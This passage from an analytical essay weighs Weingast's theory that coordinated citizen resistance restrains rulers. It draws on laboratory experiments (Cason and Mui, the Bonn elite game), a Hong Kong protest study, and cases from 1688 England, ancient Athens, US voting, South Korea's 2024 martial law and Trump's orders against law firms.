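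Even when everyone knows about the fraud, a ruler can divide his opponents. Magaloni (2010), in *The Game of Electoral Fraud and the Ousting of Authoritarian Rule*, adds elections to Weingast's game by replacing his two groups with two opposition parties. The ruler can steal votes from one and buy the other's acquiescence with seats. But a party that accepts the fraud may lose the voters most opposed to the regime to the other opposition party, which can make the bribe less attractive. This risk is smaller when the parties' voters differ sharply in ethnicity or religion, because they are less willing to switch. If the opposition unites, its protests may make the army less willing to defend the ruler.

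In Magaloni's model, a ruler may choose to give up control of the count if he expects to win, some of his opponents would protest even a clean election, and those protests now do him too much harm. An independent electoral commission then lets him prove that he won. Magaloni sees this in Mexico in the 1990s, when the ruling party let such a commission run elections.

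## Experiments on coordinated resistance

A threat that works leaves little trace in the historical record because nobody has to carry it out. In a laboratory, researchers can set the payoffs, change one rule at a time and count how often a ruler transgresses. Cason and Mui did this with students at Purdue University in the United States and Monash University in Australia. In each round, one student played the ruler and two played citizens, earning money according to the payoffs of Weingast's full game. The instructions used neutral terms and avoided any mention of rulers or robbery. "Person 1" chose one of four "earnings squares", and "Persons 2 and 3" each replied with X or Y.

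In the 2007 experiment, the students changed groups at random after every round. When the citizens could not communicate, rulers kept to the limits in only 7 per cent of rounds. In other sessions, each citizen could tell the other whether she intended to challenge. Rulers kept to the limits in 25 per cent of rounds when the citizens sent their messages after the ruler's move, and in 37 per cent when they sent them before it. The messages were not binding, so they should have changed nothing if the players had cared only about their own earnings. Cason and Mui report that Rigdon and Smith (2010) repeated the experiment and also found that messages reduced transgressions.

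When rulers could read citizens' messages, citizens sent different ones, and rulers used what they read to choose whom to rob.

### Resisting at one's own expense

The messages had an effect because some beneficiaries were willing to lose money to stop the ruler. A challenge costs a beneficiary one or two points, but across all of Cason and Mui's treatments, including the later ones with repeated play, beneficiaries challenged divide and rule roughly 10 to 30 per cent of the time. Victims challenged it 30 to 60 per cent of the time.

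Other experimenters had already found people who behave this way. Cason and Mui cite Fehr and Gächter (2002) on "altruistic punishment", in which people pay to punish conduct they disapprove of even if they will never meet the offender again. Beneficiaries in the 2007 experiment may also have had a selfish motive. Each session had only three rulers, so a citizen met the same one about every third round and might have hoped that resisting would deter him later. But she paid the full cost of her own resistance and would have shared the benefit with five other citizens.

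### Repeated play

Weingast expected repetition to solve the problem of divide and rule. To test this, Cason and Mui ran 42 more sessions with 378 new students. Some groups of three stayed together for 50 rounds and others for eight. In a third arrangement, the experimenter rolled an eight-sided die after each round and broke up the groups when it came up 8. These games lasted eight rounds on average, but nobody knew which round would be the last. In half of the treatments, the citizens could send each other messages that the ruler could not see.

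These results are from the 2012 version of the study and leave out the first 20 rounds, when the students were still learning. A joint challenge means that both citizens resisted an attempt to divide and rule.

| Groups | Rounds with a transgression, without messages | Rounds with a transgression, with messages | Joint challenges, without messages | Joint challenges, with messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
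| New group every round | 92.5% | 75.3% | 7.1% | 14.8% |
| Same group for 50 rounds | 67.4% | 44.3% | 14.0% | 22.4% |
| Same group for 8 rounds | 79.8% | 60.1% | 8.4% | 16.0% |
| Same group until the die shows 8 | 87.9% | 53.2% | 9.5% | 26.9% |

Nearly all of these transgressions were divide and rule, in which the ruler robs only one citizen. Rulers who tried to rob both citizens often met a joint challenge, and after the first ten rounds 95.5 per cent of transgressions were against only one.

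Repetition alone clearly reduced transgressions only when groups stayed together for 50 rounds. The evidence was weaker for the eight-round games, and there was no significant effect when the die decided how long the game lasted. The modest fall in that last case came from a single session, in which rulers transgressed 40 per cent of the time, compared with an average of 97 per cent in the other five. Cason and Mui call repetition alone "far from sufficient" in the abstract of the version they published in 2014. In Weingast's equilibrium, the ruler would never transgress.

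The rulers had good reason to keep using divide and rule. It earns a ruler 8, or nothing if both citizens challenge it, while lawful rule earns 6. In any one round, divide and rule therefore earns more on average as long as the chance of a joint challenge is below 25 per cent. The rate of joint challenges exceeded 25 per cent in only one of the eight treatments, the one where the die decided and the citizens could send messages.

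Sessions with identical rules also turned out very differently. When groups stayed together for 50 rounds and could send messages, rulers transgressed 10 per cent of the time in one session and 94 per cent in another. One would expect this of a game with several equilibria. But each of those sessions had only three groups, so a few unusually stubborn or public-spirited students could also have caused much of the difference.

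In Cason and Mui's 2015 experiment, where groups took the place of individual players, messages again helped to deter rulers even with repeated play.

### What happened to beneficiaries who resisted

Unlike Weingast, Cason and Mui expect the ruler to turn on a beneficiary who resists. Citizens should therefore resist most in the early rounds, while they are still learning about each other. By the later rounds, either the ruler has stopped transgressing or the citizens have stopped resisting.

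The students' behaviour fits this account better. In games with messages and the die, citizens jointly challenged 33 per cent of attempts to divide and rule in the first three rounds and 16 per cent in later rounds. In the eight-round games with messages, the rate fell from 26 to 11 per cent.

Rulers also targeted beneficiaries who had resisted them. Cason and Mui looked at eight-round games in which the ruler transgressed at least six times. In nine of these games, only the beneficiary challenged him in the first round, and in eight of them he made her his next victim. When both citizens challenged him in the first round, he made the beneficiary his next victim in 10 of 13 games. The samples are small and exclude games in which resistance succeeded.

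Across all the repeated games, a beneficiary's challenge more than doubled both the odds that the ruler would make her the victim instead and the odds that he would stop transgressing. A challenge by the victim had no clear effect on either. In 30 of the eight-round games, the ruler tried divide and rule at some point but later settled into lawful rule, and a beneficiary had resisted him in 26 of those games.

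To see how much this danger mattered, Cason and Mui ran a version of the eight-round game in which the citizens swapped labels at random every round. The same three people stayed together, but the ruler could no longer tell which citizen had resisted him. Beneficiaries challenged him 30.2 per cent of the time, up from 12.8, and joint challenges rose from 8.4 to 24.8 per cent. Private messages had raised joint challenges only to 16 per cent in the same game. Because the payoffs and the length of the game did not change, this is strong evidence that the students' willingness to help a victim depended heavily on whether the ruler could punish them for it.

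### Why the beneficiary's message mattered most

In the treatments with messages, the citizens faced 2,312 attempts to divide and rule. Added together, they went as follows:

| Who said they would challenge | Number of cases | Cases in which both did |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 461 | 0% |
| Only the victim | 1,107 | 2% |
| Only the beneficiary | 173 | 19% |
| Both | 571 | 59% |

A beneficiary learns little from a victim's promise to fight, because every victim, selfish or not, wants help and would fight if she were sure of getting it. A beneficiary's message is more informative because beneficiaries differ. One who cares only about money will acquiesce whatever the victim does, so she gains nothing by pretending she will fight. One who wants to stop the ruler has good reason to say so, because the victim may not fight otherwise. The victim can therefore put some trust in a beneficiary who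 says she will fight.

That trust is limited, since two citizens who had both announced a challenge still failed to carry it out together 41 per cent of the time. But messages made victims less likely to fight alone. Only one citizen challenged in 28 to 42 per cent of cases without messages, depending on the treatment, and in 22 to 29 per cent with them. Messages were also a better predictor of what citizens would do than their past resistance was, because a citizen who has challenged the ruler before may not do so again when she could be his next target.

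### Elites who did not share

A threat can also work by making the people at the top more generous. Chatziathanasiou, Hippel and Kurschilgen (2020), in *Do Rights to Resistance Discipline the Elites?*, tested this with a different game, played by students in Bonn. Six players meet in random pairs for at least 50 rounds, and each player chooses whether to claim a prize or concede it. If one claims and the other concedes, the first gets 10 and the second gets 1. Otherwise, both get nothing. A lottery ranks the six players at the start, and the higher-ranked player in each pair is supposed to claim.

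Nothing enforces the ranking, which serves as a focal point, and it did not work very well. Groups earned 47 per cent of what they would have earned if everyone had followed it. This was much more than the 17 per cent expected in the equilibrium where everyone ignores the ranking, but many players refused to concede for a payoff of 1. Chatziathanasiou and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008), in which even slightly unequal payoffs made focal points much less effective. A constitution with clear instructions may therefore fail to coordinate people if some must accept much less than others.

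In some groups, players could overthrow the ranking. If all three pairs failed to agree in the same round, a new lottery assigned the ranks. In some groups, a player who had just won 10 could also give part of it to her partner. High-ranked players who feared an overthrow could use these gifts to keep the others content.

Elites gave about as much when they could be overthrown (2.1 on average) as when they could not (2.0). Fourteen of the 15 groups that allowed both gifts and overthrows removed their first elite. The players who had started in the top three ranks ended up with about 3.6 per round, compared with 4.6 in groups where nobody could overthrow them.

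Six of these 15 groups had no overthrows in the second half of the game. Their high-ranked players gave away 2.5 on average in that half, compared with 1.4 in the other nine groups. They also earned more, 5.0 per round against 3.3, so their generosity left them better off. These players had already been giving more in the first half, before they reached high rank, so they had not learned to be generous by watching the first elite fall. The lottery had happened to promote generous people, and the others then left them in place. In these groups, the power to overthrow an elite worked by replacing it, and the threat alone had little effect.

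Chatziathanasiou and colleagues suggest that the high-ranked players were too short-sighted to protect themselves. Another possible explanation is that three people shared the top ranks, so each could leave the giving to the others, as each merchant in a crowd can leave the marching to the rest. One generous player could not prevent an overthrow if the other two were stingy. The players also had no rule specifying how large a gift was enough. Weingast's ruler is a single player who knows exactly which acts will bring him down, so he should be easier to deter than this elite.

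The same three researchers use these results in *Does the threat of overthrow discipline the elites?* (2020) to question a well-known theory that European elites extended the vote and built welfare states because they feared revolution. The experiment casts doubt on the idea that elites respond automatically to such a threat. It is weaker evidence about elites who could meet in a cabinet or parliament and agree on what to concede.

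Inequality can also make people less willing to defend the rules. Chatziathanasiou and colleagues describe an experiment by Ryvkin and Semykina (2017) in which players could replace a democracy that protected their property with an autocrat who promised to share everything equally but could rob them. Players were more likely to choose the autocrat when inequality was high.

### A protest march in Hong Kong

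In Weingast's game, a group is more willing to resist if it expects the other group to resist too. Most recent models of protest assume the same of individuals, and Gehlbach and colleagues treat it as characteristic of mass protest. *Protests as Strategic Games* (Cantoni, Yang and colleagues, 2019) tested this assumption on a real march.

Every year on 1 July, the anniversary of Hong Kong's return to China, opponents of the Chinese Communist Party's rule marched through the city. In 2003, about half a million people took part, and the government withdrew a security law. A week before the 2016 march, Cantoni and colleagues asked students at a Hong Kong university whether they planned to go and how many other students in the study they thought planned to. About 17 per cent said they would go or probably would. The day before the march, the researchers told a random two-thirds of the students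 this figure. They paid students for accurate guesses about turnout, and two weeks later asked the students whether they had marched.

Students who had guessed too low now expected more of the others to march, and those who had guessed too high expected fewer. The percentages that Cantoni and colleagues report correspond to these numbers of marchers:

| Student's first guess | Told the true figure? | Students | Marched |
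|---|---|---|---|
| Below 17% | No | 288 | 10 (3.5%) |
| Below 17% | Yes | 585 | 8 (1.4%) |
| Above 17% | No | 113 | 1 (0.9%) |
| Above 17% | Yes | 248 | 18 (7.3%) |

Students were less likely to march after learning that more people planned to, and more likely after learning that fewer did, which is the opposite of what the models assume.

Only 37 of the 1,234 students marched, so the size of the effect is uncertain. If three more of the 113 students in the third row had marched, the difference between the last two rows would have been about two-fifths smaller. The difference between the first two rows is only weakly significant. But the two comparisons involve different students and show effects in the same direction. Students who wanted to please the researchers, or who took a high figure as a sign that the cause was good, would have produced the opposite result.

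Cantoni and colleagues suggest three reasons for it. If a march needs a certain number of people to succeed, students who expect a large crowd can leave it to others. The students also thought that a larger march was more likely both to succeed and to bring a violent crackdown. And joining a small march shows more commitment than joining a large one. Some students marched after learning that the crowd would be smaller than they had thought. Their friends had more extreme political views than other marchers' friends did, which fits this last explanation.

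The result limits what Weingast's model can explain, but does not refute it. In the model, two groups must both challenge the ruler, so each is indispensable, whereas no single student was indispensable to a march of 26,000 people. News of a larger turnout gives a student, like a merchant in a crowd of a thousand, more reason to march only while the total is still short of what is needed. Beyond that point, it gives her a reason to stay at home. One group's resistance should therefore encourage others most when there are only a few organised groups and they know they need each other.

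People may encourage each other more in some kinds of protest than in others. Cantoni and colleagues point out that the Hong Kong marches were part of a long-running movement, so a student who missed one could go to the next, and that the city's government still protected basic freedoms of speech and association. They expect people to encourage each other more in a single uprising that will either bring down a dictator or end in defeat.

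Studies from other countries find that protest spreads. Cantoni and colleagues cite research in which an online social network increased protest in Russia, mobile phones increased it in Africa, and Chilean students were more likely to protest if their classmates did. But people can also learn from a phone or a classmate where to meet and how bad the government is, so these studies don't isolate the effect of expecting a larger crowd.

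Taking part in a protest may also make people more likely to protest again. In a later Hong Kong experiment, Bursztyn, Cantoni and colleagues (2020), in *Persistent Political Engagement*, gave randomly chosen students an indirect incentive to attend one protest. Students who attended because of the incentive were more likely to attend another protest a year later. Their political beliefs and preferences had not changed, so something else must have brought them back, perhaps the people they had marched with. A march can therefore strengthen resistance over time even if a forecast of high turnout keeps some people at home.

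### From students to states

Students in Cason and Mui's experiments typically earned between US$25 and US$40 at Purdue, and a citizen who challenged the ruler alone lost one point. People who resist a real ruler alone may lose their jobs, their freedom or their lives, so the experiments probably overstate how many beneficiaries would take that risk. But they also leave out much that helps real opponents, such as parties, unions, churches and years of acquaintance. It is therefore hard to say whether joint resistance is more or less common outside the laboratory, and a figure such as 44 per cent does not measure how often governments break the law.

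The comparisons between treatments are more useful. If students stop helping victims when the ruler can identify who helped, with only a few dollars at stake, people would probably be at least as cautious when the ruler has prisons. The games without messages show that expecting to interact again is not enough to make people defend each other, even in a group of three where each knows that nobody else can help in her place, and coordination is harder in a large, divided population.

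There is also some evidence that choices in the laboratory reflect behavior outside it. Chatziathanasiou and colleagues cite a Swiss study in which people's choices in an experiment predicted whether they supported redistribution in national referendums. This makes it more plausible that people in politics differ in generosity as the players in Bonn did. It doesn't show that people who fought to gain power are as generous as students who won a lottery.

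The neutral instructions also limit the results. They kept the students' political opinions out of the game, but they left out the law too, so nothing told Cason and Mui's citizens that taking points from one of them was a breach, or that others would regard it as one. The experiments therefore gave the students Weingast's problem without the public constitution he proposed as its solution. Private messages partly served the purpose of a constitution, but only between two people who could ask each other directly.

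## Evidence from England, Athens and modern states

Unlike real citizens, the students in these experiments had no laws to defend. History has many cases of citizens resisting a ruler who broke a law, but these cases are a misleading sample because rulers tend not to transgress where they expect resistance.

Suppose the citizens of 70 countries out of 100 would act together against a transgression, and each ruler has a 90 per cent chance of judging correctly whether his own citizens would. Of those 70 rulers, 63 hold back, while 7 transgress by mistake and face a revolt. In the other 30 countries, 27 rulers transgress safely and 3 hold back by mistake. A historian would count 34 transgressions and 7 revolts, and might conclude that citizens resist about one time in five, although citizens in 70 of the 100 countries would resist. This underestimate grows as rulers judge more accurately. If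 they were right 99 times in a hundred, only about 2 per cent of transgressions would meet resistance.

The 66 countries without a transgression are hard to interpret too. A ruler there may fear his citizens, respect the law or find nothing worth taking. PolicyEd's *Why Do Some Democracies Survive While Others Fail?* summarises work by Sonia Mittal and Weingast, who call a democratic constitution self-enforcing if the people with the power to disrupt democracy choose not to. By that definition every democratic constitution that lasts is self-enforcing, so its survival can't also be evidence for Weingast's explanation. That would take separate evidence of why the powerful held back. Mittal and Weingast also cite a finding that the median democracy lasts only sixteen years.

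Researchers can sometimes avoid the problem by studying a change in what citizens know, as with the election observers in Armenia or the turnout figures in Hong Kong. Otherwise the most useful cases, including Weingast's own example, are those in which a ruler misjudged his subjects, because they then have to carry out their threat to punish him.

### How James II united his opponents

Between 1679 and 1681, the Whigs, a party of English politicians, tried to bar James, the Catholic brother of King Charles II, from inheriting the throne. The Tories defended his right to it. After the attempt failed, the Crown issued new charters to many boroughs, the towns that sent members to Parliament, and used them to disenfranchise its Whig opponents. North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, report that these boroughs returned 104 members in the mid-1680s, only one of them a Whig.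 In the model's terms, the Whigs were the victim and the Tories the beneficiary, and the Tories did not resist the purge.

James became king in 1685 with the support of a Tory Parliament and lost the throne within four years. Koyama's *Political and Institutional Development in England* (2026) traces his fall to his attempt to replace his supporters. James suspended the laws against Catholics and against Protestants outside the Church of England. He gave Catholics military and civil offices that the law closed to them, and he ejected the fellows of an Oxford college from posts that people regarded as a form of property. The Tories had backed him as defenders of the Church of England, and he was now attacking it. In June 1688, seven leading peers, Whigs and Tories among them, invited William of Orange to invade. William held the chief office in the Dutch Republic and was married to James's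 Protestant daughter Mary. He landed in November, leading figures deserted James, and the king fled to France in December.

James may have underestimated the chance that the two parties would unite against him, but he wasn't trying to take from everyone. Koyama describes him building a new coalition of Catholics and radical Protestant dissenters. These groups would have replaced the earlier beneficiaries of his rule, but they could not protect him.

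The timing also fits the model. Until June 1688, James's heir was Mary, so a Tory could expect the trouble to end with his reign. Then the queen gave birth to a son, who would be a Catholic king. Suppose that fighting does a group 6 units of harm and the king's policies do it 1 unit a year. Ignoring discounting, a group that expects the policies to last ten years will fight only if it thinks the other group is at least 60 per cent likely to join in. If it expects them to last thirty years, 20 per cent is enough.

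When Parliament offered William and Mary the crown in February 1689, it also presented them with a Declaration of Rights, which listed things James II had done and called them illegal. These included suspending laws, raising money and keeping an army in peacetime, all without Parliament's consent. In North and Weingast's account, the removal of Charles I and then of James II made the threat of removal credible to future kings, and the new settlement set out what would trigger it. A Whig and a Tory who disagreed about almost everything else could both recognise a tax that Parliament had not voted for as a violation.

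Koyama has tested how far the Tories really changed sides, using biographies of 750 men who sat in Parliament during the attempt to exclude James. Of these, 228 also sat in James's own Parliament of 1685:

| | Supported the Revolution | Opposed it | No recorded stance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 Whigs | 15 | 1 | 20 |
| 66 Tories | 22 | 18 | 26 |
| 126 others | 24 | 25 | 77 |

Koyama calls this a remarkable rate of defection for Tories, and it shows that the Whigs had help from men who had once defended James. But with a split of 22 to 18, the Tories were far from acting as a single player, and two-fifths of them left no record of their view. James fell even though one of the two "groups" was almost evenly divided.

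In 1688 there was also no group that gave up a bribe to defend another, which is the condition that makes Weingast's theory hard to satisfy. The Tories did nothing when the Crown was attacking only the Whigs. They resisted once they were victims themselves, as the basic game predicts when a ruler robs both groups. William also brought a Dutch army, so the English did not enforce limits on the Crown without outside help.

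By Koyama's figures, England had a standing army under the Crown's control in 1688. James had expanded it from about 9,000 men under his brother to more than 30,000 by that November, but he lacked commanders who would stay with him. North and Weingast assume there was no such army, and think the outcome would probably have been different if there had been one.

### What the Revolution changed

If the new settlement restrained the Crown, kings after 1689 should have kept promises that earlier kings broke. North and Weingast looked for evidence of this in public borrowing. In 1617, James I borrowed about £100,000 in London for one year at 10 per cent. He refused to repay the loan when it came due, and the lenders waited until 1628. In 1672, Charles II stopped payment on more than £1 million of debt.

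In 1688, the English government owed about £1 million, or 2 to 3 per cent of national income. By 1697 it owed £16.7 million, about 40 per cent. The interest rate on its long-term loans fell from 14 per cent in 1693 to between 6 and 8 per cent at the end of the decade, and to 3 per cent in the 1730s. Because lenders were offering far more money at lower rates, North and Weingast infer that they had come to trust the government.

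The fall in rates is weaker evidence than it looks. Sussman and Yafeh (2006), in *Institutional reforms, financial development and sovereign debt Britain 1690-1790*, find that British rates stayed high and volatile for four decades after the Revolution, partly because of wars and instability. British rates also moved with Dutch rates, which suggests common causes, and Britain did not borrow more cheaply than European states that protected property less well. Sussman and Yafeh conclude that financial markets do not reward institutional reform in the short run. The growth in the amount of borrowing is stronger evidence for North and Weingast, though a government fighting a long war against France also had far more reason to borrow.

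Murrell (2017), in *Design and evolution in institutional development*, denies that 1688 was a turning point. He finds no new rights in the Bill of Rights, the statute that put the Declaration into law, and no break in the economic data, which show progress beginning earlier. Steve Pincus and James Robinson, in *What Really Happened during the Glorious Revolution?* (2011), agree that the written rules were not very new but think the Revolution mattered because it changed how politics worked in practice. Parliament met every year, and the Whigs came to power with their own economic programme. Cox (2012) also defends the Revolution as a constitutional watershed, though he emphasises different reforms from North and Weingast.

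Most of this dispute concerns credit and growth, and the coordination model could be right even if its supporters lost that dispute. Two parties might agree on when to resist a king without making him a better borrower. Murrell's legal finding bears more directly on the model, but a focal point does not have to be new, and an old right that everyone knows may work better than a new one. It is harder to explain why the Tories did not come to the Whigs' defence in the early 1680s, when these old rights already existed. A supporter of Weingast can answer that in 1689 leaders of both parties agreed on one public list, just after they had removed a king, and that nobody had done this before.

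Pincus and Robinson's account is a more serious challenge to this theory. If kings behaved because they needed money from Parliament every year, they would have behaved without any fear of revolt. North and Weingast credit both the threat of removal and Parliament's agreement to give the Crown enough tax revenue, which removed much of the Crown's motive for seizing property. No later king lost his throne for breaking the terms of 1689, which is what we would expect either if the threat worked or if later kings never had much reason to test it.

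### Courts without police in Athens

Ancient Athens fits Hadfield and Weingast's later model better than England after 1689, which had a powerful Parliament. In that model, a public institution decides what counts as a wrong and private people do the punishing. Hadfield and Weingast studied Athens with Federica Carugati in *Building Legal Order in Ancient Athens* (2015). The Athenian democracy was stable and prosperous for most of two centuries, although it never gave enforcement to a strong central authority.

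Athens had no public prosecutors and hardly any police. Any citizen could prosecute an offence against the public. Several hundred citizens, chosen by lot, heard both sides and voted the same day. A man who won a private suit had to collect what the loser owed him, often with friends to help. If the loser resisted, the winner could sue again, and the loser then owed the city as much as he owed the winner. People in debt to the city lost their rights as citizens, and any citizen could take action against a debtor who tried to use them.

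Carugati and colleagues argue that these institutions created common knowledge and gave private enforcers a reason to act. When the winner of a case asked a neighbour to help seize a debtor's goods, the neighbour knew that hundreds of jurors had heard the case. He also had a reason to agree, because he might need the same help one day.

Athens fits Hadfield and Weingast's account imperfectly. The account requires enforcers to be able to predict what the institution will call a wrong, but Athenian statutes often left their main terms undefined, and juries gave no reasons and were free to ignore earlier verdicts. People may have predicted verdicts well enough from shared customs, but the evidence is thin. About a hundred courtroom speeches survive, mostly from wealthy litigants and usually without the result. They show what speakers thought would persuade a jury, but not how often the losers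 paid.

The Athenians also tried to coordinate resistance to anyone who overthrew the democracy. After a short-lived coup in 411 BC, citizens publicly swore to kill anyone who did so, and a law of 336 BC declared anyone who killed a would-be tyrant free of guilt. In *Death to Tyrants!* (2014), the historian David Teegarden argues that measures like these made people readier to strike first because they could expect others to follow.

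The oath did not prevent the Thirty, a group of oligarchs backed by Sparta, from taking power in 404. But when about seventy exiles returned to fight them, the force grew to around a thousand within months, and Athens restored its democracy in 403. People may have joined because they expected others to join, or because they hated the Thirty, who had killed many citizens and driven out others.

A public rule did not protect people when the majority itself broke it. In 406 BC, the Athenian Assembly condemned eight generals to death in a single vote instead of trying each one separately. Some citizens threatened to challenge the motion in court, but the crowd forced them to back down, and nobody outside the majority was strong enough to stop it.

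### Rights that organisations defend

In modern states, unions, churches and parties can do on a larger scale what an Athenian litigant's friends did for him. Adam Chilton and Mila Versteeg's *How Constitutional Rights Matter* (2020) compares the rights in the constitutions of nearly 200 countries with measures of how far governments respected them. People exercise some of these rights through organisations, such as religious freedom and the rights to form unions and political parties, and hold others as individuals, such as free speech and freedom from torture. Governments tended to respect the organisational rights more where the constitution guaranteed them, but a guarantee generally made no such difference for the individual rights.

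This is roughly what we would expect from the problem of the merchant in the crowd. A union has staff, money and members it can call out on strike, and it may cease to exist if the right is lost. People who want the police to stop torturing suspects also have a common interest, but each can leave the work to the others.

The causation could also run the other way, since a country with strong unions is more likely to write union rights into its constitution. Chilton and Versteeg use statistical controls, case studies and survey experiments, but constitutions are not randomly assigned. They are also cautious about the size of the effect, arguing that organisations can slow down a government that wants to repress people but will rarely stop a determined one.

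Their result is also weak evidence about divide and rule. A church that defends religious freedom is defending itself, but Weingast's equilibrium requires it to defend unions too. In 2017, Russia's Supreme Court banned the Jehovah's Witnesses, who were well organised and had a constitutional guarantee of religious freedom, and larger groups did not defend them.

### Voters who punish their own side

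Elections let citizens punish a politician with almost no personal sacrifice. In *Democracy in America?* (2020), Matthew Graham and Milan Svolik tested how readily they do so by asking 1,691 Americans to choose between pairs of imaginary candidates. The candidates' parties and policies varied at random. Some candidates also took an undemocratic position, such as ignoring court rulings by judges from the other party or closing polling stations in areas that supported that party.

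Candidates who took an undemocratic position lost about 11.7 per cent of the vote on average. But some of the contests were between two candidates of the same party, so voters could punish one without abandoning their party. Voters who strongly preferred one side rarely abandoned it. Graham and Svolik estimate that in realistic contests only about 3.5 per cent of voters would put democratic principles first. If a candidate who would have won 52 per cent of the vote loses 3.5 per cent of his supporters, he still wins with 50.2 per cent. A candidate who would have won 51 per cent is defeated by the same loss. A threat of this size can restrain only politicians who expect a close race.

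Graham and Svolik also studied a real election. In 2017, a Republican candidate for Congress in Montana assaulted a reporter the evening before election day, after many people had voted by post. They compared postal votes with votes cast on the day and found that voters in the most partisan areas did little to punish him.

These voters are like beneficiaries who acquiesce, because their candidate's victory is worth more to them than the harm from his conduct. This comparison assumes that they recognise his conduct as a transgression, but later research suggests that voters often do not. In *Rationalizing Democracy* (2023), Suthan Krishnarajan ran survey experiments in the United States and 22 democracies. People tended to see undemocratic behaviour as democratic when it served a policy they liked, and lawful behaviour as undemocratic when it served a policy they disliked. On this evidence,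 many voters disagree about what counts as a transgression, the problem Weingast began with, rather than knowingly trading democracy for policy. This disagreement is also a problem for his remedy, because people who interpret a rule in their own side's favour will not treat the same act as the signal to resist.

Alia Braley and colleagues, in *Why Voters Who Value Democracy Participate in Democratic Backsliding* (2023), found that Americans were more willing to break democratic norms if they believed their opponents would do so, and that most overestimated their opponents' willingness. People who were given accurate figures became more committed to the norms and less willing to vote for candidates who broke them. This is some of the best evidence for the part of Weingast's theory that concerns expectations, since the researchers directly changed only people's beliefs about others. But it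 comes from survey answers, and nobody had to give up an election they cared about.

Results from actual elections suggest that voters punish transgressors, but only slightly. Janet Malzahn and Andrew Hall compared Republican candidates for statewide office in 2022 who had denied the result of the 2020 presidential election with those who had not. The deniers did about 3 percentage points worse, enough to lose some close races. Two years later Donald Trump, who had led the denial, won the presidency.

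### Martial law in South Korea

On 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law, and soldiers and police blockaded the National Assembly. The constitution requires a president to lift martial law if a majority of the Assembly demands it. The model predicts that people will resist together when a rule is this clear, and that a president who knows this won't try to break it. Yoon did try, so either he misjudged how people would respond or the model leaves out something that mattered to him.

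South Korean lawmakers broke through the blockade and voted to repeal martial law, which forced the cabinet to lift it within hours (Kim 2026, *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon*). All 190 members present voted for repeal, including 18 from Yoon's party.

The vote to repeal martial law was an easier test than it seems, because opposition parties held 192 of the 300 seats and could pass it without votes from the president's party. Impeaching him required 200 votes, eight more than the opposition held. On 7 December, nearly all of his party's members walked out and the motion failed. A week later they took part, and impeachment passed with 204 votes, at least 12 of them from his party.

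In the model's terms, the beneficiaries first acquiesced, and then enough of them joined the challenge. The ballot was secret, but during the walkout anyone who stayed behind to vote was easy to identify. Once the whole party took part, a member could vote against the president without anyone knowing. Cason and Mui's beneficiaries also resisted more when the ruler could not tell who had resisted. This is only one case, though, and much else happened that week, including huge protests and new revelations about the night of 3 December.

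Yoon seems to have cared how people would classify what he did. Xinhua's *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years* (2026) reports that prosecutors accused him of sending drones over the North Korean capital in October 2024 to provoke the North and create a pretext for martial law. The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges* (2026) reports that the appeal court called the plan highly reprehensible. Kim reports that the Supreme Court found Yoon had bypassed members of his cabinet and falsified the official proclamation to hide this. Yoon would have had little use for a pretext or a falsified proclamation if he had thought that only soldiers mattered. He apparently expected people to be less willing to resist if martial law looked legal.

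By late 2026, the courts had punished Yoon heavily. The Constitutional Court removed him from office in April 2025. In February 2026, he received a life sentence for insurrection, which he appealed. The Supreme Court upheld a separate seven-year sentence in July, and on 4 December an appeal court gave him 23 years in the drone case, down from 30. But in September an appeal court acquitted him of perjury, ruling that he did not appear to have lied about his plans for a cabinet meeting, according to The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon acquitted of perjury in appellate trial* (2026).

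The refusal of a few hundred soldiers explains the outcome at least as well, and it may have mattered more that night than anything the parties expected of each other. The soldiers at the Assembly were armed but did not use their weapons to stop the vote, and one commander later testified that he had not carried out an order to drag members out. He and others may have thought the orders were wrong. They may also have feared prison, since South Korean courts had convicted two former presidents in 1996 for a coup and a massacre under martial law.

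### Law firms that settled and law firms that sued

In early 2025, President Trump issued executive orders against several large American law firms with links to his opponents or to cases against him. The orders threatened the firms' security clearances, their access to federal buildings and their clients' government contracts. A ruler divides and rules when he picks targets one at a time and leaves the rest hoping to be spared. In the one-shot game, the firms he has named give in and the others do not come to their defence.

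Much of this happened. Paul Weiss, one of the first firms Trump named in an order, settled within a week and promised $40 million of free legal work for causes it shared with the administration. Its chairman told his staff that other firms had tried to poach its clients and lawyers instead of helping. Eight more firms made deals although Trump had not named them in an order, and the nine promised $940 million of work in total. More than 500 firms signed a court brief supporting Perkins Coie, another target, but few of the largest did.

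The law firms Perkins Coie, Jenner & Block, WilmerHale and Susman Godfrey sued separately instead of settling, and each won in a federal district court in 2025. This cannot happen in the basic game, where a group that challenges alone always loses. A court can let one firm win by itself, provided that officials obey the court.

Masnick (2026) wrote in July, in *To Dodge A Fight With Trump, Law Firms Cut Deals*, that the firms that fought were still winning in court, while those that had settled faced a new fight with Trump over their deals. If so, acquiescing left them less safe than they had hoped. Weingast's trigger strategy relies on this prospect to make beneficiaries resist, but the new fight came too late to affect these firms' choice.

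The orders seem to have changed behaviour even where they failed in court. Masnick, a harsh critic of the firms that settled, notes that large firms are mostly missing from legal challenges to the administration's policies. Law360's *Boutique Firms Emerge As Trump Admin's 'Achilles' Heel'* reports that small firms have taken on an outsize share of such cases because they fear retribution less. A small firm with few federal contractors among its clients has less to lose, so it needs less confidence that others will join in.

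The closest thing to a joint challenge is a suit against the whole set of orders by the American Bar Association, which represents lawyers across the profession. The suit was still before a judge in the second half of 2026. Law360's *DOJ Renews Bid To Oust Susman From ABA Trump EO Case* reports that the Justice Department wanted the judge to disqualify the association's lawyers, who come from Susman Godfrey, one of the four firms that sued.

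The firms' different businesses could explain their choices without any coordination problem. A firm that earns most of its money from mergers needs the goodwill of regulators and may lose clients at the first sign of trouble, while a firm that relies on litigation needs to protect its reputation for fighting. Each might have made the same choice whatever it expected the others to do. The Paul Weiss chairman's complaint suggests that support from other firms would have mattered to him, but he also had an obvious reason to shift some of the blame to them.

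## The rival view: rulers bound by accepting the law

The South Korean commander who did not carry out the order to drag lawmakers out of the National Assembly may have feared prison, or he may have thought the order was wrong. Only the first motive fits clearly into the sanction account. The acceptance account gives more weight to the second, both in rulers and in the officials they depend on.

### Austin's sovereign and Hart's gunman

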